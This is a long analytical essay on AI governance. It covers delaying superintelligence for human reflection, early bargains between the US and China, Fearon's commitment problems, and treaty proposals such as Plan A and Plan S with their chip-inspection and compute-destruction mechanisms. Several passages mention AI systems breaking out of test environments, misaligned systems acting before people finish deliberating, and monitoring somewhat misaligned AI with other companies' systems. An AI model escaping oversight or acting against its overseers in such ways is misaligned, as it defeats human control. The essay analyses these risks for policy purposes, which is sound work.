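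The models' most important limitation for reflection is that they include only one benefit of waiting, a lower chance that everyone dies. If a launch went perfectly and people lived for 1,400 years, but under values they would have rejected after thinking longer, the outcome would count as a complete success in the models. The models therefore include the downsides of waiting for reflection but omit nearly everything that reflection is meant to achieve.

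People who care mainly about future generations reach a very different answer. Christiano estimates that each year's delay in settling space reduces the future's value by about a billionth. On that estimate, a fifty-year pause would be worthwhile if it made the future better by one part in 20 million. Some utilitarians object that this case for delay assumes too much, because most of the future's value might survive if AI systems replaced humanity and led happy lives. But people would need the extra time to work out, among other things, whether such systems would be conscious and whether their lives would be good.

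Better medicine could make waiting much less harmful. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, without superintelligence. A fifty-year delay might then make sense, because most people now alive could still expect to see the end of it. Ord's proposal leaves room for such medical progress, since it would hold back superintelligence but allow narrower and safer tools. But the progress may come too late for people who are already old, because clinical trials take years even when AI designs the drugs.

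Bostrom shares Hanson's fear that a pause might never end. People may put off a launch each time the date arrives. Even if they don't procrastinate, the decision-makers may always be people in reasonable health who would personally gain from waiting a few more decades, and their successors would then be in the same position. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this, so the danger is greatest under a single dominant power or a tightly enforced global agreement. Those arrangements would also do the most to protect people from competitive pressure.

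### Why time might not be enough

Dai no longer asks only for time. He now proposes a "Long Self-Correction", because he thinks the name "long reflection" suggests that humanity's main problem is a shortage of thinking. In his view, people are too flawed to build or oversee very powerful AI, or to serve as the standard for its values, and they would still have those flaws during any pause.

He lists eight human flaws that he thinks would be hard to fix even with help from AI or more intelligent humans. People have no moral theory that works, and they are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy without realising it. Much of their morality is a competition for status that discourages careful thought, and many of their strongest desires are for things that one person can gain only if another loses. They are easily misled by flattery, charismatic leaders and plausible arguments. They don't understand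 philosophy well enough to know how to get better at it, and they keep mistaking partial solutions for complete ones.

Dai's formula assumes that any problem becomes solvable if people wait long enough. The Long Self-Correction casts doubt on that. If uncorrected flaws capped the chance of solving each problem at 80%, the chance of solving all four could never exceed 41%, however long people waited. Raising the cap to 90% would raise that limit to 66%. In a very long pause, correcting the flaws could therefore be worth more than adding another century.

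Dai is hopeful because humans have somehow made progress on these flaws over a very long period. He wants to preserve the conditions in which that happened and give nobody the power to stop the progress permanently. Ord agrees with so much of this that he regards the two proposals as parts of the same thing, although he isn't sure what it means to say that humans are bad at philosophy. But Ord would make humanity safe from catastrophe first and then reflect, while Dai doubts that humanity can be safe until the flaws are largely corrected, because flawed people might lead the process astray or end it early through overconfidence. Both would want the process to happen before anyone builds superintelligence (see *Must the agreement come before the transition?*).

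Several readers were less convinced that patience would help. One attributed much of the apparent moral progress to technology, since machines made it easier to do without slaves and television made it more rewarding to appear kind. If so, a pause that held back technology might also hold back the improvement Dai is counting on. Another thought the real obstacle was weak large-scale coordination, which Dai mentions only in passing. A third warned that the result might depend on accidents such as the order in which people encountered ideas, so two equally patient societies could reach very different results.

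Somebody also asked how anyone would know when humans had become safe. Dai doesn't offer a test, and without one it would be hard to set an end date in an agreement. Overconfident people could declare the work finished after twenty years, and cautious people could still want more time after a thousand.

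## Must the agreement come before the transition?

Governments could negotiate an agreement now to make time for reflection, or they could wait until better AI can help them draft it and check that everyone complies. The deferral argument favours waiting because AI seems likely to make a treaty easier soon, but by then one side may no longer have a reason to sign.

### Bargaining before anyone has won

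MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that some agreements are possible only behind a veil of ignorance. The phrase comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who imagined people choosing their society's rules without knowing their place in it. In an AI race, the competitors really don't know who will win. The United States and China could each promise that if it reached superintelligence first, it would respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Most people would value a guaranteed 20% of all power and resources more than a 20% chance of controlling everything, so both sides could gain from exchanging such promises before the race is decided. Afterward, the winner would have no incentive to share.

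Forethought describes the same trade from the favourite's side, arguing that 80% of a very large pie would be much better for the United States than an 80% chance of the whole pie and a 20% chance of nothing. Together, the two examples form one bargain, in which each side swaps its gamble for a guaranteed share equal to its chance of winning. Tomasik (2013) had already argued more generally, in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, that rivals with different values may both do better, on average, by compromising than by fighting for everything.

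The argument also applies within a country. Today nearly everyone in the United States might agree that no small group should be able to take over the government, and society could act together to prevent it. As it becomes clearer who stands to gain enormous power from AI, those people will do more to hold on to it, and by then it may be too late to restrain them.

Some preparation also takes too long to leave until later. Treaties and institutions can take years to negotiate, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think superintelligence might not speed this up much. The countries that founded Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, began with interim agreements. They started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and these came into force four years later. If AI compresses a century of technological progress into a decade, about 90 years' worth would happen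 in those nine years.

Political terms and chief executives' tenures also usually last years, and finding a replacement can take months or longer, so whoever is in charge when an intelligence explosion begins may well be in charge for most of it. Voters and company boards who want careful people making decisions during that period would have to choose them beforehand.

MacAskill and Moorhouse add that early rules can become lasting precedents. Countries are now setting norms for autonomous weapons, which could affect how many armed drones they build later. In 2025 they expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027. The last significant one, the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, had survived almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. It bars countries from claiming the Moon as territory, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed it when neither could be sure of landing there first.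 This is a modest example of a bargain behind a veil of ignorance, but both governments gave up little by signing, since no one was close to profiting from the Moon.

### Alice and Bob run out of time

Christiano describes a similar missed opportunity for Alice and Bob, the rivals whose AI systems compete while they think. Suppose Alice and Bob start talking before either knows who will end up more influential. They talk slowly, in whatever way is most comfortable, while their AI systems compete at full speed. Before they agree on anything, it may be obvious that one of them is vastly more powerful. Both would have preferred an early agreement to treat each other with respect, but they can no longer make one without knowing the outcome.

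This is a problem for decoupling, which was supposed to let people reflect for as long as they liked. Alice's AI can protect her resources while she thinks, but it can't keep Bob uncertain about who is winning. Rushing into a precise agreement isn't a good answer either, because it might take both of them far from the kind of deliberation they wanted.

Christiano suggests the competitors could quickly make a minimal agreement and leave the details for later. They might promise to cut themselves off from news of the competition until they have settled on something better. Or they might agree to divide the resources long after the competition is over, according to a detailed prediction of what they would have agreed to if they had never learned who won.

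Two private people could perhaps isolate themselves in this way, but a government could not, because it has a country to run and its generals will want to know who is ahead. The agreement to follow a prediction is more practical, but the loser would have to trust the winner to make the prediction honestly and then follow it.

Another of Christiano's suggestions relies less on promises. After winning, Alice waits for technology to improve and then simulates what Bob would have done if he had won. If Bob would have run the same kind of simulation, Alice can't be certain that she is the real winner rather than a simulation run by a victorious Bob to find out how generous to be to her. That gives her a selfish reason to be generous to him. The approach works only if she takes this possibility seriously, and a ruler who has just won control of the world may not. Christiano calls these approaches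 pretty weird and admits that he has no real solution, though the problem worries him less than persuasion does.

### What each side would accept

The value of an early bargain depends on how much people care about getting a larger share. Suppose, for illustration, that the value of a share of all power and resources rises with its square root, so a quarter of everything is worth half as much as the whole. A side that gives itself a probability *p* of winning everything, and expects nothing if it loses, values the race at *p*. A guaranteed share *s* is worth √*s*, so the side will accept any share above *p*².

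If two sides each expect a 50% chance of winning, each needs only 25% of the total to accept a deal, which leaves half to bargain over. If each expects a 70% chance, at least one is overconfident, but each needs only 49%, so a deal is still possible. At 75%, each needs about 56%, and no deal can satisfy both. When both sides are equally confident, a deal is possible only if each puts its chance of winning below about 71%.

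If the two sides agree on the odds, some bargain remains possible until the race is over, but the terms get steadily worse for whoever is behind.

| The leader's chance of winning | Least the leader accepts | Least the other side accepts | Most the other side could get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (nobody leads) | 25% | 25% | 75% |
| 80% | 64% | 4% | 36% |
| 95% | 90% | 0.25% | 10% |
| 99% | 98% | 0.01% | 2% |
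| 100% | 100% | Nothing | Nothing |

Uncertainty about who will win fades gradually, and the share an underdog can expect from an agreement shrinks as its chances fall. An underdog that could have had a third of everything when its chances were one in five can hope for a fiftieth when they are one in a hundred.

Two evenly matched sides would do well to settle early. Suppose they could agree today on half each, but if they wait, one will pull ahead until its chance of winning is 80%, and they will then agree to split 80/20. To a side that thinks it equally likely to end up ahead or behind, waiting is worth no more than a guaranteed 45%. But a side that is more than about 58% sure it will pull ahead would rather wait. Optimism can therefore delay a deal even when it isn't strong enough to prevent one.

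Rivals have often been more optimistic than that. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gives the example of Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence and knew how far its army had improved over the previous decade. It could not just tell the Russians this, because they would have had no reason to believe it, and revealing its plans would have made the plans less likely to work. Russia refused to make real concessions, and Japan went to war. If "almost certain" means 95%, then under the square-root rule Russia would have wanted 90% and Japan 25%, leaving aside the costs of fighting.

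AI developers have secrets of the same kind. A government can estimate the size of a rival's data centres from satellite images, as the post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* points out, but it is much harder to find out which algorithms run inside them. The problem will get worse if companies keep their best models internal for longer. Each side would then know about its own breakthroughs but not the other's, which could easily make both overconfident.

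People who value power in proportion to their share of it also have little to gain from an early deal. For them, a guaranteed 20% is worth the same as a 20% chance of everything. Someone who wants to fill as many galaxies as possible with happy people might feel this way, since the last galaxy would do as much good as the first. A ruler who cares mainly about being supreme might even prefer the gamble. If two actors with proportional values agree on the odds, they gain nothing from a bargain, and if either is even slightly overconfident, no split will be acceptable to both. They need some other reason to avoid the race, such as the danger it poses to them.

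### Reasons to wait

Fear of a disaster may well grow as AI becomes more capable, and it could make a deal much easier. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Suppose both sides believe this and, to be conservative, count a catastrophe as no worse than losing. The two sides that could not agree because each expected a 75% chance of victory would then need only about 41% each to accept a deal. Two evenly matched sides with proportional values would need 42.5% each, so even they could gain from a deal.

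People might take the danger more seriously after an accident. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a hypothetical future in which governments shut down a dangerous AI system and delete all its copies. They treat the incident as a warning of worse to come and agree to restrict new training runs. OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 also followed alarming incidents. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reports that concern is already rising, and cites polling in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

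Waiting for a warning has two problems. First, the warning may come when one side is already far ahead, or it may be the catastrophe itself. Second, the warning will probably be about safety. A system that breaks out of its test environment frightens everyone, but nothing so dramatic happens when a government uses an obedient AI to pursue mistaken values. A treaty prompted by an accident might therefore end as soon as engineers fixed the fault, before anybody had used the time to reflect.

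Evenly matched rivals have the most to share under the bargaining arithmetic, but they may also find a bargain especially hard to keep. In the model of *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, racing is most tempting when rivals are nearly equal, because cutting corners is then most likely to decide the winner. With a larger gap, the leader may be willing to pause for safety even if the laggard keeps racing.

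Later AI could also make promises easier to check and enforce. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that two countries might programme their automated militaries to obey a treaty, in a way each could verify, or that a third party might build "treaty bots" to enforce it. They think most major countries would already prefer a world without biological weapons, but can't be sure that the others would comply. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* suggests that AI systems might avoid familiar failures of diplomacy if they could bind themselves much more firmly than people can. Its scenario is a world where no system has yet gained a decisive advantage. To help, the technology would have to arrive before anyone won the race, but the same progress in AI could also produce a winner.

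Greater wealth might make relative position matter less. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite evidence that richer societies spend more on safety and are less likely to go to war. If people enjoyed more of the wealth from AI before AI became catastrophically dangerous, they would probably handle the dangerous stage more carefully. According to *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, when the potential gains are very large, getting a substantial share of them matters more than making that share a little larger.

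The square-root rule misses this effect because, under that rule, the share each side needs doesn't depend on the size of the prize. Suppose instead that every doubling of wealth is worth the same, and that each side starts with one unit that it keeps even if it loses. If each side thinks it has a 75% chance of winning a prize of ten units, each needs just over half the prize to accept a deal, so no split satisfies both. With a prize of 100 units, each needs only about 31%, so a deal is possible.

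However, this reason to wait is weaker than it seems. The calculation depends on how large the sides expect the prize to be, and someone could explain its size to them today. Wealth could also eventually have the opposite effect, because people who already have everything they want for themselves may spend the rest on goals for which twice as much is twice as good, like settling galaxies. A guaranteed share would then be less attractive to them.

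Early agreements may also contain bad terms. The Outer Space Treaty repeatedly refers to "the Moon and other celestial bodies", as though the Moon were the most important, although the other bodies in the solar system contain vastly more resources. Such mistakes can last a long time. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined major treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the environment, and found none that specified conditions for ending the whole treaty. Most covered only the withdrawal of individual countries before the treaty had achieved its purpose. AI that could enforce an agreement indefinitely would make bad terms even harder to escape.

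Finke recommends a fixed period of limits on AI development, during which a new organisation would work out when development could safely resume. Forethought likewise wants major new laws and institutions to lapse after perhaps 20 years unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson similarly argued that every constitution naturally expires after 19 years. An expiry date can also help get an agreement signed. Intelsat attracted countries other than the United States partly because its first agreements were temporary.

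### Would an early promise bind the winner?

The case for acting early assumes that a promise made before the parties know who will gain power will still hold once they know. Fearon's work on commitment problems suggests that it may not. He considers two states in a dispute, one of which is about to become stronger. Both know each other's strength and motives, and there are settlements that both would prefer to war. But the rising state can't credibly promise not to demand more once it is stronger, because no higher authority can hold it to its word. If the declining state expects to lose enough power, it does better by attacking before that happens.

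A simplified version with invented numbers shows why even a generous offer may fail. Suppose the states are arguing over something worth 1 a year for 20 years. The declining state has a 50% chance of winning a war today but only 10% from next year, and fighting would cost it 1. War now is worth 9 to it (half of 20, minus 1). If the declining state keeps the peace, the rising state can give it the full 1 in the first year. After that, the declining state can expect only what it could get by fighting, which is 0.9 (10% of 19, minus 1). Peace is therefore worth 1.9 to the declining state, so it attacks.

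Fearon stresses that the distrust in this example comes from the situation, and that the weaker side fears the peace it would have to accept later more than it fears a future attack. Nobody involved is irrational or unusually aggressive. Powell (2006) finds the same basic mechanism in disputes over anything that affects future bargaining power, such as the fate of Czechoslovakia in 1938. A pause in AI development could be such a concession, because whoever pauses may have less bargaining power the following year.

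Superintelligence could cause a far larger shift in power than any Fearon studied. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* puts the chance that a country developing it alone would gain a decisive strategic advantage at more than 50%. Other countries could then no longer punish that country for breaking treaties. If its rivals did not expect it to keep an early agreement, the agreement would do little to reassure them, and they might attack before it gained that advantage.

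In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use such an advantage to threaten their survival. They identify two reasons ordinary reassurance might fail. Penalties that look enormous today could seem trivial to a country that AI had made many times richer. The country's leaders could also be replaced, or the prospect of overwhelming power could change what they wanted.

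A large sacrifice does not prove that a government will show restraint. A government that secretly planned to dominate everyone would willingly make one to keep its rivals from attacking, and it might give up more than a restrained government would, because it would gain more by surviving until it won. Reputation is also a weak constraint. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments may have no later opportunity to retaliate.

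A firmer approach would be to build AI systems that cannot or will not help their owners dominate other countries. But Patell and Guest point out that rivals would have to examine the known systems and be convinced that there were no secret ones. The restriction would also have to survive as each AI system helped build the next. And if engineers could make a restriction that durable, somebody could use the same technique to lock in badly chosen or malicious principles.

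Patell and Guest are more hopeful about cases where rivals are uncertain. A rival government may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that the United States would misuse it. The rival may also expect to catch up eventually, so a promise would not have to last forever. In such cases, a modest increase in confidence might be enough to prevent an attack.

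The square-root rule gives a rough estimate of how confident a government must be in its rival before an agreement to share is worth signing. If a government has an even chance of winning and knows it would keep an agreement to split everything equally, signing is worthwhile as long as it thinks its rival is at least 41% likely to comply, even if it would get nothing should the rival win and break the agreement. But a government that means to break its own word loses nothing by signing, so the other side learns very little from a signature alone.

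Fearon also mentions transferring the sources of power themselves as a partial remedy. A rising state may have good reason to give some of them away if that keeps its rival from attacking. For AI, these could include chips, data centres or control over parts of the supply chain. Forethought notes that essential parts of chip production are in Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, which should give these places considerable bargaining power early in an intelligence explosion. That power would fade if the leader learned to make everything itself. If a country handed over such assets now, its rivals would not need to trust its future leaders as much.

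The timing matters here more than the wording. A leader can transfer chips or accept inspectors while it still needs something from the other side. After it has won, it could still make a gift, but nobody could make it do so. An early agreement is therefore most useful if it changes what the eventual winner is able to do, and least useful if it only records what the winner has promised. Which arrangements could achieve this is the subject of *What could be agreed, and would it hold?*

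### Reflection before or after superintelligence

People who favour a long period of reflection differ on when it should happen. Ord's *The Precipice* did not say explicitly whether the long reflection would come before or after artificial superintelligence (ASI). Wei Dai asked him about this in the comments on *The Long (Self-)Correction*, and Ord replied in 2026 that he "did envisage it as being pre-ASI" and thought that MacAskill had too. One of his reasons was that humanity can reflect without taking the risk of building superintelligence, with the help of narrower tools such as Wikipedia and programs that prove theorems.

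MacAskill now uses the broader idea of viatopia, a society well placed to reach a very good future. In Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, he counts a society as a viatopia if the expected value of its future is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. He compares it to the higher ground that lost travellers seek when they don't yet know where to go. A viatopia would probably have material abundance, very low risk of catastrophe, good ways for people to reflect and argue, and enough stability that nobody could easily overturn these conditions.

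MacAskill treats the long reflection as one possible kind of viatopia but, as Dai pointed out, he explicitly places viatopia after superintelligence. He also suggests that reflection might not need much calendar time, given how much thinking superintelligence could do. Whether he is right depends on how many steps of the reflection have to happen at human pace.

The two positions need different agreements. Ord's requires the world's powers to hold back superintelligence, possibly for thousands of years, so the agreement has to come first. MacAskill's lets them build it and relies on the society that follows being a viatopia, meaning one that is well placed to reflect. If a single ruler controls that society and has no interest in reflecting, it won't be a viatopia, however good the advice he can get.

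MacAskill's version therefore still requires an early agreement, though it can leave most of the thinking until later. Some of its conditions, such as stability and the absence of a dominant ruler, depend on how the race ends, and his own argument about the veil of ignorance implies that people should try to secure them beforehand.

### What needs an early agreement

Forethought describes the transition to superintelligence as already beginning so, strictly speaking, it may be too late for an agreement to come first. The deadline that matters is the point at which one side is clearly going to win, and governments may recognise it only after it has passed.

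A guarantee of time to reflect should be agreed before one side wins, because afterward the winner decides how long everyone else may deliberate and whether to listen to the result. The same goes for guarantees that no country or small group will take everything, especially those that involve handing over assets. Inspectors, verification technology and competent officials also have to be in place early because they take years to train, build or appoint.

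Some irreversible actions need at least a temporary ban. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the solar system for now, so that society can use superintelligence to work out how to govern space before settlement begins. People could agree to such a ban without knowing how the galaxies should be used. Digital workers also need a provisional rule, because companies could create billions of them before anyone had settled whether they suffer.

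The argument for deferral is strongest for the larger questions of value and for technologies that will probably arrive late in the intelligence explosion. The questions of value can wait, and probably should. Nobody has to decide now between a future full of pleasure and one in which people get what they want, or write a final charter of rights for digital minds. Nanotechnology and technology that reshapes people's preferences will probably both arrive late, so MacAskill and Moorhouse would also defer most preparation for them.

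Governments can also agree early to rules that bind them only later. Forethought suggests rules for space that would take effect only once an intelligence explosion had begun or the space economy had reached 1% of the size of the Earth's. A government that thinks neither will ever happen gives up almost nothing by agreeing, and one that thinks either might happen doesn't yet know whether the rules will help or hurt it.

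Expiry dates protect people from bad early terms, but an agreement that lapses after superintelligence arrives would reopen negotiations when everyone knows who has won. The winner could wait for the date and decline to renew. A safer agreement would let the rules on how to use space or develop AI expire, but permanently guarantee each side's share and its right to help write the next rules.

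## What could be agreed, and would it hold?

Most proposals for slowing AI aim to make it safe. Any time they give people to decide what AI should be for is usually a side effect. The five proposals in the table range from slowing nearly all advanced development to banning one use of AI.

| Proposal | What it delays | For how long | Who has to join | How others might notice cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
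| Plan A | Superintelligence | About ten years | The United States and China, then other countries with large AI programmes or chip industries | Published research and inspected data centres |
| Plan S | All new frontier models | Until the world is ready, possibly decades | Nearly everyone | Chip counts, inspections and spying |
| Pre-deployment agreement | The use of a finished system | Months or a few years | The few developers close to finishing | Inspectors at those developers |
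| OpenAI's charter promise | Nothing, but it removes one competitor | Until the rival finishes | OpenAI and one rival | OpenAI would still be competing |
| Ban on interstellar missions | Settlement of other star systems | Until there is wide consent | Everyone able to launch | Watching launch sites and power supplies |

### How Plan A would work

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario it recommends. Its previous scenario, *AI 2027*, was a forecast that ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In *Plan A*, the American government makes consistently good decisions, while China and everyone else behave as the project expects they would. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, said in Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single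 year".

The deal begins in 2029, and the first job is to find the chips. Only a few companies design or make advanced AI chips, so the two governments put inspectors in the factories and order the companies to sell only to licensed customers. Most existing chips sit in data centres too large to hide, and sales records should lead to many of the others. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote part of the scenario, says in *Introducing Plan A* that he and his co-authors expect the governments to find 98.5% of them.

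Training then stops for about six months while engineers install monitoring equipment. Existing data centres keep serving customers, but devices fitted to the machines prevent large training runs. After that, new models come only from data centres that the other side can inspect.

Under the proposal's policy of total research transparency, when training resumes, companies have to publish how they build their models, including the algorithms and alignment methods, and their training centres post public logs of their work. Companies keep the finished weights private, because anyone who downloaded them could strip out the safeguards. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he pushed for publication because he doesn't trust ordinary auditors. A company could do a great deal in the month between two visits, or pass off dangerous work as harmless alignment research. A rival firm reading the logs would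 have the expertise and the motive to object.

Each country regulates its own companies, without a joint regulator. It also watches what the other allows and complains if something alarms it. The two governments agree on a ceiling for AI capabilities and raise it together. Over a year or two, they bring in the other countries that matter.

Chips keep accumulating during the deal, so if it collapsed in 2033, a country that had been a year from superintelligence in 2029 might then be only a month away. The last part of the mechanism addresses this with "mutually assured compute destruction", which lets each side destroy the other's new data centres. Under one method, American chips would stop working unless China kept sending them a code, and Chinese chips would need a code from America. Under a cruder method, America would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own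 in Canada. If the deal failed, American and Canadian forces would move in on the Chinese data centres, and China would wreck the machines to keep them out of American hands. Kokotajlo thinks this is less likely to start a world war than missiles aimed at Virginia.

### What the ten years are for

In the scenario, AI matches top human experts in nearly every profession by the mid-2030s, and development then pauses at that level for several years, mostly to allow time for alignment research. The authors think people could keep AI of that level under control even if it were somewhat misaligned, by running it in guarded data centres and having AI systems from other companies watch it. During the pause, huge numbers of copies work on how to align smarter AI. If they haven't succeeded, the pause continues.

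Around 2040, once people are confident in the result, they give AI systems control of things like nuclear weapons and keep ordinary policy for themselves. An intelligence explosion follows, although Alexander says it should wait until 2100 if the AI systems advise waiting.

The scenario does leave room for reflection alongside the technical work. Alexander describes something between research and debate about which values AI should have, and whether it should obey governments, follow the general will of humanity or look for moral truth itself. He expects each country to end up giving its AI systems its own values, or leaving the choice to companies and individuals, with the systems then bargaining over conflicts. After 2040, superintelligence solves whatever philosophical problems are solvable. So on questions of value, Plan A largely accepts the deferral argument, since it uses the extra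 time to build a trustworthy AI adviser and then consult it.

One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that the scenario treats philosophical competence as an automatic result of superintelligence. An author agreed that such competence may be very difficult to achieve, and wished the team had thought and written about it more carefully. The author hoped that many people would have access to human-level AI for years and use it to make progress.

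Kokotajlo expects people to find those years bewildering and scary. Economic growth would reach about 85% a year in 2032–33, after which governments would limit it to one doubling a year. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans would have paid jobs, and everyone would live on a generous dividend. People would have the time and money to think, but if an assembly took five years to report, the economy could by then be up to 32 times as large.

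### Plan S: stopping instead of slowing

Plan S stands for "shut it all down". In the version described in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, companies may keep running their existing models but may not create new ones. The summary is fairly sympathetic to Plan S. In its view, the best versions would stop first, spend several years working out a safe path, and then resume.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes delaying superintelligence until people can build it safely, and includes a full sample treaty with a staged start. Aaron Scher argues for such a treaty in a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* He says it has to cover the whole world and may have to last a long time. He would also rather stop soon than get gradually closer to the point where development becomes too dangerous,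 since nobody knows where that point is.

The main argument against Plan S is that treaties end. Alexander notes that the START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades and the nuclear deal with Iran barely two years. The authors fear that even a well-run shutdown could collapse within a decade or so, and that the race would then restart with little gained from the delay. A long shutdown would also give secret projects more time and leave the world exposed to dangers that AI might have reduced, such as pandemics. Kokotajlo said he would favour Plan S much more if he were convinced that deals could stay stable for decades.

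Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quoted by thezvi, thinks Plan A has the opposite weakness. He expects people using AI to work on alignment to converge on wrong answers and press ahead when the honest conclusion would be to back off. He still sees some value in trying Plan A, because it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to Plan S.

A shutdown might last longer if it didn't depend on promises. One commenter on the announcement suggested destroying the chip factories and the machines that equip them. Rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years, which would give governments time to revive the deal if it failed. An author replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried that a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would be far more powerful in a world with hardly any others.

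Dismantling the chip industry is especially relevant to reflection because it would make a second decade of pause much more likely, even if relations between the two countries went bad. Under Dai's formula for four hard problems, the second decade is worth slightly more than the first. Plan A offers only the first decade and is expected to end there.

### Could better algorithms escape a limit on chips?

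Counting chips helps only while dangerous AI needs many of them. Another commenter expected researchers to discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware. The commenter wanted governments to restrict publication, as they did with radar and nuclear weapons, which is nearly the opposite of total research transparency.

Suppose a country hides the 1.5% of chips that inspectors never found. If better algorithms triple what a chip can do every year, then after about four years the hidden chips will be able to do as much as the other 98.5% could on the day of the deal. If efficiency doubles only every two years, this will take about twelve years. The authors themselves estimate that a covert project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

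Plan A offers several replies. It tries to slow algorithmic progress by having regulators steer companies towards larger training runs instead of new methods. Publication should also discourage research, because a company gains less from a discovery it has to share. If American and Chinese officials instead supervised each other's secret research, both governments would learn of a very efficient algorithm, and either could secretly run it. Kokotajlo adds that if a small hidden cluster could reach superintelligence in two years, the huge open ones could do it within months, so anyone who believes this should be even more frightened of having no deal.

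But regulators would have to be competent. A commenter imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper on a method that makes its model slightly smarter. In this scenario, the American agency has 200 staff, who are also handling complaints about bias and an offshore data centre that harms fish. By the time anyone raises the paper with India, European and American companies have copied the method. The commenter doubted that this kind of regulation could slow progress more than twofold. Kokotajlo's own biggest worry about Plan A is similar. He fears that regulators will approve a dangerous system because they honestly think it is safe.

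### Would anyone destroy the data centres?

In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compares the growing stock of chips to dry tinder. In his analogy, people halt a fire at the city gates, then fill the city with wooden structures to help them study it. If the fire gets in, it spreads much faster than it would have at the start. The tinder also includes software, because companies would publish methods that regulators had banned, and a government that broke the deal could start using all of them at once.

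The threat to destroy data centres is supposed to prevent this, but a country that carried it out would suffer heavy losses. Suppose a country loses 100 if a rival's project ends in disaster, and loses 10 if it destroys the rival's computers and the rival retaliates. It should act once it thinks the chance of disaster is above 10%. If its economy later depends so heavily on AI that it would lose 50 from retaliation, it will tolerate any risk below 50%. The threat therefore weakens as the deal succeeds. Kokotajlo accepts that these losses would be huge and keep rising. He wants them to be high, because otherwise countries would threaten each other's computers over tariffs. He also expects both sides to value the deal more each year, because they would have more to lose.

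Davidson would rather let software improve and hold back the supply of chips, because if that deal collapsed, competitors would have to build their data centres first, which takes time. Kokotajlo called this very reasonable but preferred his own version because nobody can uninvent an algorithm, new kinds of AI are more likely to break existing alignment methods than larger copies of old ones are, and plentiful chips would make it easier to use safe methods that run inefficiently.

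Plan A has few options between complaining and destroying. The post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes and asks whether it is "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". Kokotajlo expects the process to be messy at first and hopes it will become more formal.

This matters more for reflection than for safety. A government might sacrifice half its economy to stop a rival from building something that could conquer it, but it is hard to imagine one making that sacrifice because a rival hadn't thought enough about its own values.

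### What inspectors can check

Inspectors could verify a complete stop with existing technology by going into the data centres and checking that the machines are cold and switched off. However, the machines would bring in no revenue during the stop.

Checking what a running data centre does is harder. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that this appears possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. One scheme would install simple verification hardware in data centres and build a separate data centre that both sides trust to run checks without exposing secrets. Kokotajlo thinks a crash programme could have a new generation of monitored data centres working in six to 18 months. He estimates less than $10 billion for the initial hardware and perhaps 0.1% to 1% added to the cost of each new data centre.

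Much of this equipment still has to be built and tested. The Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* recommends test sites, prize competitions and a fully verifiable data centre, which would hardly be needed if the technology were ready. Detailed rules for AI in mobile devices, and especially in weapons, may stay out of reach. They face severe political obstacles because no military wants a rival examining its equipment.

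The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists what one party might confirm about another: the properties of a training run, which safety tests it applied and what they found, how it uses the system, and how much computing power it has. Nothing on the list concerns deliberation. Inspectors can confirm that a cluster is idle, but not that anyone is using the time to think. A treaty could require each country to hold a public consultation before the ceiling was raised, and rivals could check that the consultation took place, but not whether the government had listened to it.

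Transparency might help in a less direct way. If companies had to publish the values they train into their models, citizens and foreign governments could argue about those values before the models became powerful.

### Smaller agreements

The policy researcher Haydn Belfield's idea of a pre-deployment agreement and a "short reflection" is much less demanding. In the simplest version of such an agreement, developers keep competing to build a superintelligence but promise in advance that whoever succeeds will wait before using it. This would protect reflection directly, because people would spend the wait deciding what to do with the system. The wait would need to last more than a few months, since consultations and votes have to happen at human pace.

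A promise that restricts only deployment is weak because a company could still use a model internally to design the next one or to plan its strategy. The promise would also take effect just when one side had pulled ahead, so inspectors would have to be in place before anybody knew which side that would be. And if the finished system were misaligned, it might act before people were done reflecting.

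Under an even simpler arrangement in its 2018 charter, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. The charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. Kokotajlo's median estimate in July was that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. That isn't quite the same milestone, but by his estimate a leading company could now be close to meeting the condition.

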